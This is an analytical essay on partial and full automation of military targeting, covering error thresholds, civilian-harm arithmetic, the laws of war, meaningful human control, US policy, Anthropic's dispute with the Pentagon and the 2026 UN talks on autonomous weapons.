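In *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper about CCTV, Macnish imagines an operator whose approval either sends a guard to interview a suspected terrorist or makes a remote-controlled gun shoot him. The guard, the police or a court can still release the suspect after a mistaken interview, but nobody can correct a mistaken shooting. Macnish concludes only that final false positives matter more when their consequences are worse, but whether a mistake can be corrected affects almost every step of his argument for partial automation.

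### How sure does the operator have to be?

Suppose an operator decides by weighing outcomes. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged person is a real target, *B* the good done by acting against a real target, and *C* the harm done by acting against an innocent person. On average, acting does more good than harm only if *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which means that

*q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

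If a pointless interview does a tenth as much harm as stopping a real target does good, the guard should interview the person whenever *q* is above 9%. If killing an innocent person does ten times as much harm as killing a real target does good, the operator should fire only when *q* is above 91%. In the earlier example of a camera that 100,000 people walk past, about 45% of the people the operator approved were really wanted, which is easily enough to justify an interview but far too low to justify an attack.

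To reach 91% with the same software, the operator would have to reject more than 99% of the false alerts, up from 90%, and still approve as many of the true ones. Macnish advises tolerating false alerts early on because a later check will remove them, but when the result is an attack, that last check has to be much more accurate. Someone who starts from individual rights may reject the weighing altogether.

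### Which of Macnish's premises still hold?

People who watch without software still tire and miss things. But as the Kabul strike showed, software that scans more footage does not help when analysts see a man clearly and misjudge what he is doing.

The limits of software are more serious when the result is an attack, because an enemy has a strong reason to exploit them. Unlike a shoplifter, who can only try to avoid detection, an army can also set up false targets. Ukraine, for example, has built wooden copies of its rocket launchers to attract Russian missiles.

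War also changes how innocent people behave. Lavender reportedly used frequent phone changes as one sign of membership in an armed group. People who have fled their homes may also change phones often, move repeatedly, and join message groups with strangers to find food. A model trained on behaviour from before the war could wrongly count these responses to the war as signs of guilt.

Macnish's claim that people are better than software at judging intentions is also harder to rely on. A CCTV operator who is unsure about a man crouching beside a car can send a guard to ask him. A drone crew usually has silent video from above and no troops who can reach the man, so it can only keep watching, attack or leave him alone.

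Armies also find it harder than police to learn from their mistakes. Roseville's police could count their cameras' errors because staff checked every alert. After an air strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in territory the attacker cannot enter. In 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. That method records many false positives as successes, and software trained on such records would learn to repeat the errors.

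A shortage of time can justify less checking only when the enemy causes it, as when a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile. The school in Minab had been separate from the naval compound for a decade, so any shortage of time to check it came from the pace the attackers chose.

### Fewer mistakes per attack, more mistakes in all

Macnish treats a more effective system as ethically better, other things being equal. In targeting, a system can become more accurate and still do more harm, because it also makes more frequent attacks possible.

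Suppose analysts working alone find 10 targets a day and get 20% of them wrong. With software, they find 100 a day and get 10% wrong. Each attack on a correct target kills one bystander on average, and each attack on a wrong one kills four civilians.

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with software |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a day | 10 | 100 |
| Share on the wrong target | 20% | 10% |
| Attacks on the wrong target | 2 | 10 |
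| Civilians killed in correct attacks | 8 | 90 |
| Civilians killed in mistaken attacks | 8 | 40 |
| Civilians killed a day | 16 | 130 |

The error rate has halved, yet there are five times as many mistaken attacks and about eight times as many civilian deaths. Mistaken attacks increase whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Even if the software removed every mistake, 100 attacks a day would still kill 100 bystanders.

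This only happens if a shortage of targets was limiting the attacks. Faster analysts won't lead an army to attack more often if it is short of missiles or has a fixed list of targets to destroy. More frequent attacks could also shorten the war. In this example, a war that would have lasted 80 days at the slower rate would have to end in under ten days for fewer civilians to die.

The number of attacks does seem to grow. By Kochavi's account, the Israeli army found and attacked far more targets in Gaza once it used AI. One of Abraham's sources said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which suggests that the system's capacity created a demand for names. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the United States made 1,000 attacks in Iran in the first 24 hours. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean ten attacks on the wrong target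 in a day. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three main tests for an attack under the laws of war. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept the basic principles as binding.

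Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Under the protocol, they must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about that person's status. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

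| | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Analysts can recognise a child or a surrender, but may see what they expect | Depends on whether analysts have evidence the software did not supply | Feasible for an incoming missile, much harder for people |
| Proportionality | A commander estimates the harm and weighs it | Software can estimate the harm, but a commander must weigh it | Somebody must set limits in advance |
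| Precautions | Checks are slow, but people can stop the attack | Saved time can go into checks or into more attacks | The weapon must detect a reason to stop |

Proportionality is particularly hard to automate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and may change within the hour. A fixed limit on civilian deaths does not account for that advantage. The Israeli order that reportedly let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike set the same maximum whether the target was about to launch a rocket or merely belonged to an armed group.

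A fully autonomous weapon makes the estimate uncertain too. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that users probably won't know who or what such a weapon will strike. If they don't know that, they can hardly predict how many bystanders will be near the target. The problem is much smaller for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea.

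The proportionality test is also applied to each attack separately. All 100 attacks in the example above might pass it, even though together they kill eight times as many civilians as the slower method. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about facial recognition when it said that adding up small intrusions on many people does not make each one more serious. But a death is much more serious than a small intrusion, and a government deciding whether to buy targeting software has to consider the total number of civilian deaths.

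The duty to take feasible precautions offers the best legal argument for partial automation. What is feasible depends on the tools an army has, so an army whose software can compare every target with last week's satellite image has less excuse for not doing so. Software could be especially useful for finding reasons not to attack, because wrongly flagging a barracks as a school only takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while the opposite mistake may kill children. The Pentagon's targeting platform reportedly warned of a reason not to attack before the Iran campaign, and commanders bypassed the warning.

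### The case for more automation

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for machines that choose their own targets. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is in doubt. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it could record and report abuses by the soldiers alongside it.

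Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the army's medical service. About one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

He also hopes that machines will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

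These points are serious, but most don't require a machine to make the decision. A remotely controlled drone can also wait without risking anyone's life. A camera can record abuses whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. The crew of the Vincennes needed to read their display correctly. The crews in the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes were in no danger, so people evidently still tend to see what they expect when they don't fear death. Arkin treats the claim that robots would behave better than people as a hypothesis to test, and he later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until research could show that they met this standard.

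### The case for less

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought that even if machines made fewer mistakes, being killed by one might violate a person's dignity, because no human would have considered whether that person should die. An ICRC expert similarly objects in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

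One difficulty for Heyns's argument is that ordinary weapons also often kill people whom nobody has considered. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the men in it. Civilians might also prefer the method least likely to kill them, whatever it implies about their dignity. The argument is most persuasive when an attacker singles out a particular person, because somebody could have considered that person's case and chose not to.

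In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro compares a decision to kill with a criminal trial. A computer that predicted verdicts accurately would still not give the accused a trial, because justice requires people to deliberate about the case. He thinks lawful killing requires human deliberation too. Human judgement also leaves room for mercy. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), collects accounts by soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and chose not to fire, for instance because the man was bathing or holding up his trousers as he ran.

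Bonnie Docherty's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written for Human Rights Watch, adds an argument about command responsibility. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A weapon has no intentions and can't commit a crime, so this doctrine doesn't cover its actions. A commander who knowingly sends out an indiscriminate weapon would still be directly responsible, but a merely careless one might escape conviction.

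The arguments from dignity and deliberation can also count against partial automation. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name belongs to a man has not deliberated about whether to kill him. By these standards, partial automation is better than full automation only if the person considers whether to attack.

### What would meaningful control require?

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to demand that people do more than press a button. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it results from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. They derive two conditions for meaningful human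 control from this theory.

**Tracking** means that the whole system, including the people who run it, responds to the relevant moral reasons and facts. One test is whether the system's behaviour would change if a morally important fact changed. For instance, if a barracks becomes a school, the system should remove it from the target list.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

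A person in the loop does not guarantee that either condition is met. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, a person approved each name, but the check would have had the same result whether the man was a fighter or a police officer, so it failed the tracking condition. A ship's captain may have meaningful control over a Phalanx gun without approving each shot, provided the captain knows what the gun will fire at and switches it to automatic only when no friendly aircraft are near.

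The strike on the school in Minab seems to have failed the tracking condition too, because commanders reportedly bypassed the software's warning. Adding human approval at the end would not have fixed this, since people had already approved the target. The tracing condition is harder to assess while the Pentagon withholds the names of the people who approved the target and what they knew.

The two conditions do not specify which reasons count. A weapon that perfectly tracked the reasons of a commander who wanted to terrorise civilians would be under control in one sense, but that control would make it a worse weapon. Somebody has to decide first that the relevant reasons include the laws of war, and not only the commander's wishes. The conditions also do not specify how much understanding is enough, so a procurement officer could not use them to decide whether a system passes.

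#### Four screens for an unarmed drone

To show what design for meaningful control might look like, Dutch researchers imagine a UN peace mission in which two soldiers use a drone to survey an area where insurgents operate. The drone plans its own route, avoids forbidden areas and returns to base if somebody jams its radio. It sends its findings to a tablet, where one soldier classifies them and the other makes the decisions. The drone is unarmed, but its pictures may lead somebody else to fire.

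The first design follows utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. The drone scores each option for the safety of the troops (*t*), the attitude of the local population (*p*) and its own chance of returning (*r*), and then adds up the scores with different weights:

*u* = 5*t* + 3*p* + *r*

Flying high scores 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 12. Flying low scores 2, −2 and 1, for a total of 5, so the drone flies high. If the drone can't identify an object, the tablet shows one bar for the likely benefit to civilians and another for the risk to the troops. The soldier can recalculate both for a smaller or larger area and period.

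The weights don't change the result in this example, because flying high is at least as good on every count. If flying low protected the troops better and scored 4 for their safety, it would win by 15 to 12. With that score, lowering the weight on the troops' safety from 5 to 3 would make flying high win by 8 to 7. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes a moral decision before the mission begins, and the soldier who sees only the bars may not realise it.

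The second design is based on deontology, the ethics of duties and rights. The drone obeys fixed rules, such as staying inside a boundary, and the tablet shows duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention. A button connects the soldier to a commanding officer and leaves a record of the consultation.

In the third design, based on relational ethics, the drone goes around a religious building instead of flying over it. If the drone detects a hospital, the tablet shows the hospital manager's name and photograph, with a note that people also get food and water there. The fourth design is based on virtue ethics, which is about developing good character. The tablet reminds the soldier of qualities such as courage and compassion, and of an officer who acted well in a similar case that the soldier studied in training.

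The relational screen addresses a weakness in several of the strikes described earlier by adding information that the video does not contain. An analyst in Kabul might have reconsidered if a screen had shown that Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation. But such information can be wrong, since fighters may pose as civilians. A reminder to be courageous seems less likely than the relational screen to expose a mistake.

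The researchers recommend combining the four approaches, but they drew the screens without testing them on soldiers. They leave open whether anyone could use all four during an operation, and suggest trying them in briefings and training as well. A crowded screen could itself make a tired operator look only at the largest bar.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to launch.

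The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons in advance, with exceptions for some uses such as defending ships against missiles. According to Breaking Defense, a 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

President Trump ordered another update to the directive by early September 2026. A defence official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human in the loop, but its own definition covers weapons that need no further human action. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026)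 reports on a new command that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed in October.

The Senate's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. It would also bar the use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The bill does not explain what appropriate judgement involves. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias with Kahn and worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role into law.

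#### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic tried to set similar limits by contract. It let the Pentagon use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. On surveillance, he objected that AI can combine scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. Software that can search a city's cameras raises the same worry, that watching people becomes too easy. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

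The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Both sides had a point about who should decide. A company can withhold a product it considers unsafe, but that protection lasts only until the military finds another supplier, and voters can't remove a chief executive. The dispute also barely affected partial automation. Claude reportedly helped identify points of interest in the Iran campaign, which began two days after Amodei's refusal, and neither of his exceptions prohibited this use if people approved the targets.

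### The UN talks and the missing rules for decision support

The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". They wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't predict and those that target people.

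The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that November, and any one of them could block a proposal. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported the idea or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

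On 21 November, the conference gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while one campaigner described it as "pushing the can down the road".

Even a binding treaty might not cover the systems that have raised the best-documented concerns. The talks deal with autonomous weapons, but Maven, the Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the formal decision to a person. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore still allow an officer to approve a machine's recommendations with little review.

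The ordinary laws of war still apply to that officer, including the duty to verify targets. But they don't specify how long a check should take, what the officer must see or who should count the errors. The EU's AI Act sets standards for human oversight but exempts military systems. A political declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, calls for training against automation bias but is not binding.

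The most recent promise came from the two largest military powers. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, and China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least identified a particular decision. Requiring humans to be "involved" is much weaker than requiring them to control a decision, since the officers who say they barely checked Lavender's names were also involved.
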